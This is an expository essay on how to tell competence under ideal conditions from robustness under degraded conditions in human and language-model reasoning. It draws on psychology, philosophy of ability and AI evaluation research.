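# Competence under Ideal Conditions and Robustness under Degraded Conditions in Human and Machine Reasoning

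## What competence and robustness are

Competence is the capacity to reach correct conclusions on a specified kind of task under specified ideal conditions, with clear information, enough time, and an unimpaired reasoner. Robustness is how well a reasoner maintains its performance when those conditions worsen in specified ways. Psychologists study both when they test tired or hurried people, and computer scientists do so when they give artificial intelligence systems questions cluttered with irrelevant details. A reasoner can be highly competent but not very robust, or the reverse, so people who test only competence can choose the wrong reasoner for a job.

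In an invented example, two solvers work through the same 100 problems under good, middling and bad conditions. The good condition is quiet and has no time pressure. The middling condition adds noise and time pressure, and the bad condition adds more of both. Each solver would get the same scores on a second run, so consistency (getting the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions) is not in question.

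| Problems right out of 100 | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 96 | 72 | 48 |
| Solver B | 86 | 82 | 77 |

A scores ten points higher than B in the good condition, so an examiner who tests only in that condition ranks A first. B scores ten points higher than A in the middling condition and 29 points higher in the bad one.

The good condition is the baseline condition, against which the examiner measures losses. The other two are degraded conditions. Each number in the table is a performance, meaning how well a solver did on a particular occasion under the conditions at the time. A solver's degradation curve plots its performance against how bad the conditions are. A's curve drops 24 points at each step, while B's drops four and then five. The examiner estimates competence from the baseline end of the curve, whereas robustness concerns the whole curve.

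It is only an estimate, because a score measures performance rather than capacity. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does, a distinction he takes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that passing or failing a single test does not prove whether a capacity is present. So A's score of 48 in the bad condition does not mean that A has forgotten half of what it knew.

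Which solver is better depends on the conditions it will work in. If conditions were always either good or bad, A would solve more problems correctly overall only where they were good more than about 74% of the time. Below that, B would solve more, even though it scores lower on the test most examiners would give.

Steep falls from a high start also occur in real data. *Capacity Limits Lead to Information Bottlenecks in Ongoing Rapid Motor Behaviors* describes three experiments in which people did worse as a fast movement task got harder. The most skilled performers lost the most, while some of the worst did as well under the heavier demands as under the lighter ones. The task tested hand movements rather than reasoning, and part of the pattern probably arises because people who start high have further to fall.

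### Four kinds of degradation

Conditions can be worse because the inputs are worse, there are fewer resources, the reasoner itself is impaired, or the surroundings it depends on are faulty. A reasoner may cope well with one of these problems and badly with another, so calling it robust conveys very little unless we specify which problems it copes with.

The machine reasoner is usually a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers questions by producing text piece by piece. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, that takes several actions toward a goal. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

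Worse input is the easiest kind of degraded condition to picture. Wingfield, Amichetti and Lash (2015), in *Cognitive aging and hearing acuity*, report an experiment from their laboratory in which young adults with normal hearing listened to lists of words and repeated them back. Some lists were fairly loud and some were faint. The listeners could hear the words at both volumes, since they correctly repeated lists of up to three words at either one. But on longer lists, average recall peaked at 5.8 words for the louder speech and 4.3 for the fainter. The effort of making out the faint words apparently left less memory for remembering them.

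For a language model, a comparable test is to add irrelevant text to the question. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested models on causal reasoning problems under eight conditions, which varied the added text, whether the content was realistic or abstract, and whether the model answered directly or reasoned in writing first. Google's Gemini-2.5-pro reasoned in nearly the same way under all eight. Other models' reasoning shifted more, by amounts that varied greatly from model to model.

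Having fewer resources means having less time, memory, attention or computation for the same task. In another part of Wingfield and colleagues' experiment, listeners had to stop the recording when they thought they had heard as many words as they could repeat perfectly, so they had to judge their memory while memorizing the words. With loud speech, this extra task had little effect on their recall. With faint speech, they recalled fewer words than when they simply listened. They also misjudged their limit, most often stopping at seven words instead of six even though the limit had fallen.

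The resource that matters most for a reasoning model is often its reasoning budget, the amount of intermediate text it may write before answering. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shuffled statements about lines of 4 to 1,024 people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50%. With no written reasoning, the model got 77.1% right. At low effort, it used about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per problem and got 97.7% right. At high effort, it used about 2,050 tokens and got 99.9% right.

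A shortage can also arise when the work grows and the budget does not. Jiang and Zhai asked GPT-4.1 to answer with only a yes or no, and its accuracy fell from 98.3% on lines of four people to 73.1% on lines of 1,024. Strictly speaking, a longer line is a harder problem, not a worse condition, but the effect on a reasoner with a fixed budget is much the same.

An impaired reasoner has the same inputs and the same time as before but is itself in a worse state. One example is a doctor at the end of a night shift. Another is a language model whose engineers have saved memory by rounding its internal numbers so coarsely that it makes mistakes it did not make before. A reasoner can also be impaired without being damaged. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists emotional distractors among the reasons human competence may fail to show in behaviour, and for language models it mentions "mechanistic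 interference", in which one process inside the model disrupts another.

Impairment can be hard to distinguish from bad input. Wingfield and colleagues point out that background noise and hearing loss can both degrade the speech a listener receives. Hearing loss counts as an impairment if the ear is part of the reasoner, and as bad input otherwise. An experimenter has to decide which definition to use before measuring any loss in performance.

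Faulty surroundings are unreliable tools, records or colleagues, as when a pilot reasons soundly from a broken altimeter or an agent's search tool returns garbage. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tests agents with both "user noise", meaning problems in what the user writes (a worse input), and "tool noise", meaning problems in what the tools return. In most of its scenarios, models that reasoned at length before answering had lower robustness scores than models that did not. In their written reasoning, they often failed to filter out the noise and then made up explanations that made it look sensible, which may explain the lower scores.

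That seems to conflict with *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, which found that written reasoning usually made models more robust. The tasks and the kinds of noise differ, and comparing one group of models with another cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the evidence does not justify assuming that more reasoning protects against every kind of degradation.

Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" more narrowly than this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Braiek and colleagues, who define it as a model's capacity to keep its predictive performance stable when the input data vary or change. That definition covers bad inputs but not a reduced budget or an impaired model.

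### Data limits and resource limits

In 1975 Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow proposed a distinction that helps determine whether more time or effort will make up for a bad condition. They treated performance as a function of resources, by which they meant "such things as processing effort", memory capacity and communication channels (quoted in Smith, 2003, *Course Handout*). In their idealised curve, the task does not get done at all below a minimum level of resources. Above that minimum, performance climbs as resources increase, until all the useful processing is finished and the curve goes flat.

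A task is resource-limited where the curve climbs, because more effort, time or memory would improve performance. It is data-limited where the curve is flat, because performance there depends on the information available and more effort doesn't help. *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening* (Knight, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hearing test, which is mostly data-limited. A person can detect the tone only if it is loud enough for them, and a good working memory won't change that. Most real tasks fall between the two extremes.

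Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, wrote the relation as

P = f(STP, R)

where P is performance, R is the resources a person puts in, and STP stands for "subject-task parameters", meaning everything about the task, the environment and the person that is fixed for the moment. (They thought that "data quality", the term they took Norman and Bobrow to be using for all this, was too narrow.) Their example is someone counting roosters and hens in a barnyard. The light is what it is, and so is the person's skill at telling a rooster from a hen. What the person can choose is how much attention to give the counting.

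Of the four kinds of degradation, a loss of resources is the one that changes R. Bad inputs, impairment and faulty surroundings mainly change the other term, and so move the whole curve. This is why a short deadline can ruin performance on one task but not on another, since a solver already on the flat part of the curve can lose some time and still do as well as before. It is also why extra time may not make up for bad inputs.

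Knight and colleagues tested that last possibility on 240 people. The participants heard a man and a woman speaking at once and had to write down what one of them said. The experimenters separated the voices by ear, by frequency band, by both, or not at all. They also gave each person a single cognitive score based on six tests of memory and attention. That score mattered least when the voices were completely mixed together, which is where it should have mattered most if mental resources make up for a bad signal. A listener with a better memory could do more with fragments of speech, but only when there were enough fragments.

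### Losses that are no fault of the reasoner

Even a perfect reasoner does worse when the evidence gets worse. Suppose three independent witnesses report whether a car was red, each is right 80% of the time, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The best policy is to go with the majority. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

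If two of the three witnesses are removed, no solver can score above 80%. When a solver's score falls from 89.6% to 70%, the missing evidence accounts for 9.6 points of the 19.6-point drop, and the solver's own errors account for the other 10. For example, a solver would score exactly 70% if it went against the remaining witness one time in six for no good reason.

The ceiling does not fall evenly as witnesses are removed. With two witnesses, a perfect reasoner is right 80% of the time, the same as with one, because it is usually right when they agree but can only guess when they disagree. Losing the third witness therefore lowers the ceiling by the full 9.6 points, and losing the second does not lower it further. Someone who plotted accuracy against the number of missing witnesses would see a sharp drop and then a flat line, and might mistake the flat part for an improvement in how the solver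 handles missing information.

Comparing a solver with a perfect reasoner also reveals false robustness. Imagine a solver that only ever listens to the first witness. It scores 80% with three witnesses and 80% with one. Its curve is flat because it ignores the other two witnesses, which leaves it 9.6 points below what the evidence allows at baseline. A flat curve like solver B's could come from resilience or from ignoring information that would have helped in good conditions, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

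To divide up a loss like this, an experimenter has to know the highest accuracy the evidence allows. That is easy with invented witnesses and often very hard with real medical records. In logic problems, the ceiling stays at 100% as long as the statements still settle the answer. In a separate set of problems about lines of 2,048 people, Jiang and Zhai found that high effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 67.0% to 94.0% on the original wording. On an equivalent wording that turned statements around ("Bob is behind Amy"), accuracy was 67.5% with no reasoning, 53.0% at low effort, and 65.0% at high effort, which used more than 16,000 tokens on average. The set differed from the shorter problems in more than length, so length may not be the whole cause. The statements fixed the answer in both wordings, so the model was responsible for all 35 points lost at high effort, even though a lack of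 improvement with a far bigger budget would normally suggest a data limit.

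## Competence and the choice of ideal conditions

GPT-5.4 did much better on the longest line problems in their original wording when it reasoned at length before answering. The higher score seems the better estimate of its competence, but the definition of competence does not specify which conditions are ideal. With enough help, a reasoner can give the right answer to a problem it cannot solve, so measuring competence requires deciding how much help to allow.

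### From knowledge to capacity

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it, which includes slips and memory lapses. For example, few English speakers can follow the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" when they first hear it. With a pencil and a minute, most can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. They already knew the grammar they needed but had trouble remembering three nouns at once while waiting for the verbs.

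Whether a machine knows anything is contentious, so Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence without the word "knowledge". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's "computational capacity to meet that normative standard under ideal conditions". Either can occur without the other, as when a student gets the right answers by cheating, or knows the material but panics and gets them wrong.

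This version suits both people and machines, but the capacity it describes depends on which conditions count as ideal, and the examiner chooses those conditions.

### When ideal conditions are too generous

An examiner who let any conditions count as ideal would have to accept this argument:

1. A reasoner is competent at a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds.
2. Those conditions may include anything outside the reasoner, such as unlimited time, hints, tools or repeated attempts.
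3. For almost every task with a definite answer, some such conditions would let almost any reasoner succeed. Someone could simply tell it the answer.
4. So almost any reasoner is competent at almost every task.

By this reasoning, a parrot is competent at calculus as long as somebody says the answers to it first.

Harding and Sharadin suggest in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that machine-learning researchers usually assume something like the opening premise when they talk about what a model can do. The assumption is attractive because it explains why one failure doesn't prove that a model is incapable, since the model might succeed under other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* describes the opposite mistake, which Aristotle attributed to the Megarians, a group of Greek philosophers. They held that people can do only what they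 are doing at the moment, so a builder who stops for lunch can no longer build. A sensible account of competence has to fall somewhere between the Megarian view and the opening premise.

Some conditions make success easy, and an examiner has two ways to avoid inferring competence from success under them. The examiner can limit which conditions count as ideal, or require that the success come from the reasoner and not from the help it receives.

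### Five kinds of help

Pen and paper is the easiest kind of help to allow. Millière and Rathkopf describe a student who cannot solve a maths problem mentally but solves it at once on paper. The paper holds the intermediate results, but the student still has to choose and carry out every step. A language model's written reasoning serves much the same purpose. Millière and Rathkopf also discuss Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can do extra rounds of internal processing without writing anything down. It had to complete a sentence about someone making lamps out of glow sticks in jars who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". It received no new information between these answers, so the improvement had to come from its own processing.

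Whether to allow a calculator in an exam depends on what the examiner wants to test. A calculator saves time on incidental arithmetic in a physics exam, but in an arithmetic exam it does the work the student is supposed to do.

Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute of this kind. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles. In one such puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the task is to work out what MNO becomes. The last letter moves forward by two, so the answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell then tried puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting along the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter to run code they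 write.

If the task is to notice that the last letter moves forward by two, the interpreter only helps with a secondary step, like the calculator in the physics exam, but if the task is to complete sequences in an unfamiliar alphabet, counting is part of the task and the interpreter does that part for the model. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards Webb and colleagues' view, though they grant that people also have to keep count to solve these puzzles.

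Another option is to treat the calculator as part of the reasoner. Harding and Sharadin suggest that it makes sense to count equipment as part of a model if it is the same in every test of that model. A model and the calculator it always has are then one system that is competent at arithmetic, even if the model alone is not. It would be a mistake to test the two together and attribute the competence to the model alone.

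Hints range from clarifying the task to giving away the answer. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives 57, which happens to be right. It would also have given 57 for the sum of 24 and 34, so its answer is no evidence that it can add. Other hints only make clear what the user wants. Researchers often put a few solved examples before the real question, and Harding and Sharadin think this works partly by getting the model to attempt the right task. A teacher's hint to "try induction" falls in between. A student who then completes the proof has shown that they can carry out a proof by induction, but not that they would have thought of using it.

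Repeated attempts can produce success with no reasoning at all. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and outputs text at random, so it always has some chance of producing the right answer. Suppose that a checker looks at each attempt and stops the program as soon as one is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

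1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the answer is a string of three digits and the program outputs three digits per attempt, p is 1 in 1,000, and a million attempts will almost certainly include the answer. With six digits the chance falls to about 63%, and with twelve it is about one in a million. An examiner who allows enough attempts could therefore get a near-perfect score from UNIFORM on any test with short enough answers. That score should be attributed to the checker, because it is the only component that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

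A reasoner that does its own checking is a different case. Someone who opens a three-digit lock by trying all 1,000 combinations is able to open it, even though they didn't know the combination. Searching and checking is a legitimate method, and for some problems it is the best one.

A lookup table is a stored list of questions and their answers. A table of every sum of two two-digit numbers would have 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries and would never be wrong. Millière and Rathkopf say that a language model relying on a giant table like this would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle sums that were not in the table. Harding and Sharadin are a little more lenient. They imagine Kevin, who has to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries and has memorised the right answer for every vase in the test. His perfect score shows only that he can recognise those vases. But if he had memorised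 every Ming vase in existence, they would be willing to say that he can detect forgeries.

These two positions are compatible if the task is defined precisely enough. The table is competent at adding two-digit numbers but not at adding numbers in general. An examiner makes a mistake by testing the narrow task and reporting a result about the broad one. Harding and Sharadin cite the example of Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known dataset of cause-and-effect pairs. A high score on that dataset therefore could not show that GPT-4 could work out causes in general.

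### Success that comes from an attempt

These cases all depend on whether the reasoner does the part of the work that the task is about. Harding and Sharadin propose a way to check this, adapted from the conditional analysis of ability, an old idea in philosophy that people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, its attempts at the task reliably succeed. An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation for it is that the model was aiming at the task. This doesn't require the model to have a will or desires.

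To find out whether an output was an attempt, an examiner makes two separate changes to the input. One changes the correct answer, for example by replacing 23 with 24 in "23 + 34", so the model's answer should change too. The other keeps the correct answer the same, for example by asking for "the sum of 23 and 34", so the model's answer should stay the same. A model following an instruction to say 57 will not change its answer when the numbers change. A model following an instruction to pick a random number between 50 and 60 will probably change its answer even when only the wording changes. Neither model's output counts as an attempt to add, even if it is correct.

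A model can also attempt a task incorrectly. One that adds without carrying will output 51 for 27 + 34. This is still an attempt at addition, because the output changes with the numbers but not with the wording.

The examiner gives the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and counts how many of the rest are correct. If the model reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. The examiner can therefore use different prompts for different models. Harding and Sharadin think this is fairer than using one prompt for all, because the same prompt can hinder one model and not another. The examiner also discards outputs from a prompt that gives the answer away, because they are not attempts.

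The conditional analysis has trouble with reasoners that cannot try. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, discusses a woman in a coma who would raise her arm if she intended to, but who can't form the intention. It seems wrong to say that she is able to raise her arm. Harding and Sharadin consider a similar case in which developers have trained a model so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt could get it to attempt any. The model might well succeed if it tried, yet it seems to have lost the ability. They suggest revising the analysis to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success.

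In practice, the procedure can also hide fragility. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and 60 of its answers change when the examiner rewords the questions. The procedure no longer counts those 60 answers as attempts. If 38 of the other 40 are correct, the model has a success rate of 95%, although it gave a correct and stable answer to only 38 of the 100 questions. Harding and Sharadin do warn against crediting a model with an ability when it attempts only a narrow range of questions. Examiners who use their procedure should report how many answers they discarded as well as how many of the remaining ones were correct.

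### General and specific ability

Many conditions affect whether a reasoner succeeds without supplying any of the reasoning. A trained tennis player standing on the court with a racquet and ball can serve. At home, miles from the nearest racquet, the same player can still serve in one sense but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these general ability, which the player keeps when away from the court, and specific ability, which the player has in their actual circumstances.

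Competence is a kind of general ability. It differs from performance, since a tennis player with everything they need to make a shot may still hit the ball into the net. People can also succeed by luck. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that if a golfer sinks a difficult putt, it follows in one sense that he was able to. But one lucky putt does not show that he has a general ability to sink putts like that.

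Jaster argues that a general ability depends on stable features, while a specific ability depends on temporary ones too. A man with a broken arm can do a handstand in the general sense but not in the specific sense, because his sense of balance is stable and the break is temporary, though both are part of him. Likewise, we ignore the effects of drugs on someone's brain when we ask whether they have the general ability to solve a mathematical puzzle. Some stable features lie outside the agent, since someone's ability to recognise a building depends partly on what the building looks like.

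The distinction also applies to machines. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output a model produces. The model still has the general ability to produce such outputs, but it lacks the specific ability while the filter is in place. Testing the filtered system would accurately show what its users can get from it, but would be misleading about what would happen if the filter failed.

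### Seat, shape and situation

The philosopher Ernest Sosa divides the conditions for success more finely, into a competence's seat, shape and situation. His example is driving. The seat is the driver's innermost skill, which lies in the brain, nervous system and body, according to a review of Sosa's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The shape is the driver's state at the time, such as being sober and awake. The situation is everything outside the driver that matters, such as the road and the weather. Someone with all three has what Sosa calls a complete competence.

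A drunk driver still has the skill of driving (the "seat" of the competence) but is in no condition to use it properly (the "shape"), so he lacks the complete competence until he sobers up. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso, 2021) adds the case of someone driving in a hurricane, who may have both the skill and a clear head but is in a hopeless situation. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa makes the same division for archers. Tiredness and alertness are part of an archer's shape, distance and light are part of the situation, and together with skill they determine how complete the archer's competence is.

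In these terms, impairment is a loss of shape, meaning the reasoner's current condition, while bad inputs, faulty surroundings and short deadlines worsen the situation. In people, the seat, or underlying skill, is usually easy to separate from the shape, because a skilled driver who gets drunk can drive well again once sober, without new lessons.

In language models, it can be harder to separate competence from the conditions that degrade performance. Coarsely rounding a model's weights looks like a degraded condition, but the model's competence also lies in those weights. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and design, so by their convention the rounded version is a different model with its own competence. An examiner who wants to know how much rounding reduces accuracy will find it more useful to treat the two versions as one reasoner in two states.

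Sosa still has to say which shapes and situations count. Otherwise the conditions could again be too generous, and somebody who can drive only on an empty runway in perfect weather would count as a competent driver. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, he argued in 2010 that which ones count depends partly on the conditions under which a society values good performance. We judge people's eyesight when they are sober, alert and in good light because those are the conditions in which we most want them to see well. Gómez Alonso describes this normal range as a minimum. A good driver has to cope with everything in it, but not with conditions outside it, such as hurricanes.

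This rules out the million random attempts, because hardly anyone would value a success obtained that way. It also explains why the standard depends on the purpose. In Jaster's example, a poor driver who has driven only once or twice is asked whether she can drive. She may truthfully say yes if someone needs a car moved across an empty car park, and no if they need it moved across a crowded city.

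Gómez Alonso responds to the objection that competence then depends on what people happen to want by arguing that our interests only select which of a person's many dispositions we call a competence, and don't create the disposition. A driver's chance of staying on the road in heavy rain is the same whether or not anyone cares about it.

Society may have no settled expectations about normal conditions for a new kind of machine. Harding and Sharadin advise making the test resemble the setting in which people will use the model. For example, if the model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain many of them.

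Sosa also holds that any belief that is true because of the believer's competence has a limited kind of robustness, which he calls SSS-safety, after seat, shape and situation. A belief is SSS-safe if it would also be true in similar cases where the person formed it with the same skill and in a similar shape and situation.

Paterson and Hirvelä, in *Need knowing and acting be SSS-Safe?*, argue that neither knowledge nor action needs to be SSS-safe. On their reading, SSS-safety requires that someone with the same skill would succeed at any attempt made under certain specified combinations of shape and situation. But people can differ in the combinations under which they can use their competence. For example, the specified conditions for reading X-rays might include both bright and dim rooms, while one radiologist needs a bright room. When she reads an X-ray correctly in bright light, her success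 comes from her competence, but it isn't safe because she would have misread the X-ray in a dim room.

A defender of Sosa could reply that a dim room is not similar enough to a bright one to count. That would save the condition, but the less the conditions are allowed to vary, the less robustness competence guarantees. Pino, in *Competencia, Seguridad y Situación en el Fiabilismo de Virtudes*, takes the opposite side from Paterson and Hirvelä. Some philosophers think that knowledge requires safety in addition to competence, and Pino argues that this requirement is close to trivial, since being in the right situation is already part of competence. The dispute is about knowledge, but it bears on reasoning in general. If Paterson and Hirvelä are right, someone can reach a correct conclusion through real competence even though a small change in the light would have led them to a wrong one.

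### Degrees of ability

Jaster treats ability as a matter of degree. On her view, someone has the ability to do something if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. These include situations that never arise, so a person's track record is only evidence of their ability. Context determines which situations are relevant and what proportion is high enough.

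This also explains the case of the woman in the coma. If we consider only situations in which she is in a coma, she never intends to raise her arm, so her success rate is undefined.

On Jaster's view, whether the invented solver A or B ranks higher depends on which situations are relevant. If only good conditions are relevant, A has the higher success rate. If all three conditions are relevant and carry equal weight, A succeeds 72% of the time and B about 82%. With a threshold of 80%, both have the ability in good conditions, but only B has it across all three. Competence and robustness then look more like success rates over a narrower and a wider range of situations than like two separate properties.

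A success rate leaves out how good each success is, so Jaster adds a measure of quality. Her simplified formula is

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

where SR is the overall degree of ability, R is reliability, A is achievement (the quality of what the person does), and m and n are weights that depend on the context. Suppose one weather forecaster gives an acceptable forecast on 90% of days, with an average quality of 0.6 out of 1 on those days. Another gives an acceptable forecast on only 60% of days, but with an average quality of 0.95. If failures score zero, their average achievement over all days is 0.54 and 0.57. With both weights set to 1, the reliable forecaster wins by 1.44 to 1.17. If only achievement matters, the other forecaster wins narrowly. Jaster doesn't claim that anybody does this sum in their head. Her point is that quality and reliability can trade off against each other, and that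 no single weighting is right for every purpose.

She thinks specific abilities also come in degrees, although other philosophers have treated them as all or nothing. A pianist shaky from too much coffee can still play a difficult piece, but less well than usual. Degraded conditions often affect reasoners in the same way, and a test that records only passes and failures will miss much of this effect.

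### Is robustness part of competence?

An ability that disappears when someone rewords the question doesn't seem to be an ability to do the task. Adding 23 and 34 is the same task whether the question uses the word "plus" or "sum". Anyone who understands both words and can add should get both questions right. If a reasoner regularly gets one right and the other wrong, its successes must depend on something in the wording rather than on an ability to add.

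Harding and Sharadin describe a similar fault in BERT, an early language model. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that BERT's high scores on tests of whether one statement follows from others depended largely on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Jiang and Zhai's competence-based evaluation reflects the same concern, since it requires correct answers across equivalent wordings.

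The argument assumes that the reasoner understands both wordings. A child who can add but has never come across the word "sum" will fail the questions that use it. One changed answer could also be a slip. Only a pattern of failures on wordings that the reasoner demonstrably understands would show that it can't do the task.

On the other hand, a mathematician who has been awake for thirty hours may lose her way in a proof that she has taught for years, then give the whole proof the next morning without relearning any of it. The simplest explanation is that she knew it all along. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin say that Kevin doesn't lose his ability to spot forgeries whenever he is distracted or the lighting is poor.

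Distinguishing competence from robustness is also useful in practice. If competence included resistance to tiredness, we might judge both someone who never learned the proof and someone too tired to give it "not competent". We could not tell from that judgment that the first person needs teaching and the second needs sleep.

Both arguments could be right if wording and tiredness are different kinds of feature. On this proposal, robustness to a change is part of competence if the changed feature belongs to the task, and is separate from it otherwise. Belonging to the task has to mean that the task, as the examiner has described it, covers cases that differ in that feature. It can't mean that the feature affects the correct answer, because neither the wording nor the mathematician's tiredness does. For example, the task of adding numbers given in everyday English covers both "plus" and "sum",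 but knowing a proof does not include being able to recite it after thirty hours awake.

The proposal gives sensible results in several other cases. Translating an arithmetic test into French leaves the answers unchanged, but nobody would conclude that an English student who did badly on it can't add. Harding and Sharadin have a similar rule, under which only the changes that a model could meet in use are a fair test of whether it is making an attempt. A strong chess player who blunders with seconds left on the clock may still be excellent at the ordinary game, but the blunders show that the player is poor at blitz, because playing fast is part of blitz.

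Whether a failure counts as a lack of competence or a lack of robustness can depend entirely on how the task is described. A doctor who diagnoses well by day and badly at four in the morning is competent at diagnosis but not robust to tiredness. If the task is to cover the night shift, the same doctor is not competent at it. A hospital may need to know both how well the doctor diagnoses when rested and whether the doctor can cover the night shift.

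The proposal makes clear what the dispute about letter puzzles is about, but doesn't settle it. Lewis and Mitchell treated unfamiliar alphabets as part of the task, while Webb and colleagues treated counting along a shuffled alphabet as a separate demand. They could agree on every test result and still disagree about what the task was.

The choice of ideal conditions is also open to abuse. After a failure, a model's defenders can narrow the task to the wordings on which the model succeeded, and its critics can widen it to include every possible difficulty. If the task includes every difficulty, every loss of accuracy counts as incompetence, and there is no baseline left from which to measure robustness. The best protection is for the examiner to write down before the test which wordings, states of the reasoner and time limits the task covers. These should depend on the purpose of the test,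 so a hospital that needs diagnoses at four in the morning should include tiredness, while a university that wants to know who understands a proof should leave it out.

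## Robustness, consistency, reliability and generalisation

Measuring robustness requires specifying the degraded conditions as carefully as the ideal ones. Published definitions differ in how fully they describe degraded conditions.

### Definitions in engineering standards

Software engineers have long used the definition of robustness in the glossary of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 1990). Shahrokni and Feldt (2012) quote it as the degree to which a system can function correctly "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, attributes the same wording to a 2010 joint standard. An invalid input is one that the program should not accept, such as the date 31 February, and the correct response may be an error message. Similarly, a reasoner given contradictory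 evidence may do best to point out the contradiction.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate definition of robustness for AI systems in its standard 25059. arc42, a website about software quality, gives it as the degree to which a system can maintain its correctness "under any circumstances". No system could meet that definition literally, since every computer stops working without power. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, requires only "a variety of circumstances", and uses "robustness" and "generalizability" as two names for one property.

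These definitions also disagree about what counts as success. The IEEE definition concerns whether a system works correctly under stress, while the other two concern whether it maintains its level of performance, whatever that level is. A system that is right 20% of the time in all conditions does badly by the IEEE definition and perfectly by the other two.

The definition from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, is more useful for designing a test. It covers how small a disturbance can disable a system and which kinds of disturbance the system is especially vulnerable to, both of which an examiner can measure.

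### The level and shape of a degradation curve

A reasoner with no competence at a task can still get a perfect score on any robustness measure that divides accuracy in bad conditions by baseline accuracy. For example, a reasoner that answers "yes" to every question scores 50% on a test where half the correct answers are "yes", like Jiang and Zhai's questions about lines of people. It also scores 50% in a noisy room, with one second per question, or with the questions blacked out. Its degradation curve is flat, so the ratio is always 1.

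Describing a curve therefore requires both its level (how high it is) and its slope (how fast it falls as conditions get worse). A solver that drops from 96% to 60% has a much steeper slope than the reasoner that always answers "yes", but it is more accurate in every condition. Anyone choosing between the two should compare their accuracy in the conditions they expect to face.

Two curves can also fall by the same amount in different ways. Suppose two solvers both score 95% in silence and 55% in the loudest of five levels of noise. One loses eight points at each level, while the other stays at 95% through the third level and drops to 55% at the fourth. Engineers call the first pattern graceful degradation, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its account of robustness.

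When performance declines gradually, a supervisor can notice the first few errors and reduce the noise. But the solver that fails abruptly is the better choice if the noise is guaranteed to stay below the fourth level. Abrupt failure is most dangerous when nobody knows the noise level at which it happens.

An average can make abrupt losses look gradual. If a solver has ten problems and each becomes impossible for it at a different level of noise, its average accuracy will fall gradually, ten percentage points at a time. But someone who depends on the answer to one of those problems will see it go from right to wrong in a single step.

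Many people have experienced the flat part of such a curve. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann used to ask how he could still think, speak and walk after three glasses of whiskey. Von Neumann knew that this was enough to change the thresholds at which his neurons fired.

### Consistency over repeated attempts

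A test of consistency keeps the conditions the same, whereas a test of robustness has to change them. Solver A in the invented example was consistent but not robust. An agent can also be robust without being consistent if it is right on 80% of its attempts however the user words the request.

Inconsistency is easy to mistake for a lack of robustness. Suppose an examiner gives each task in two wordings to this agent, which succeeds 80% of the time regardless of wording. One attempt will succeed and the other fail 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. To find out whether wording matters, the examiner also has to repeat the original wording and compare how often the result changes in each case.

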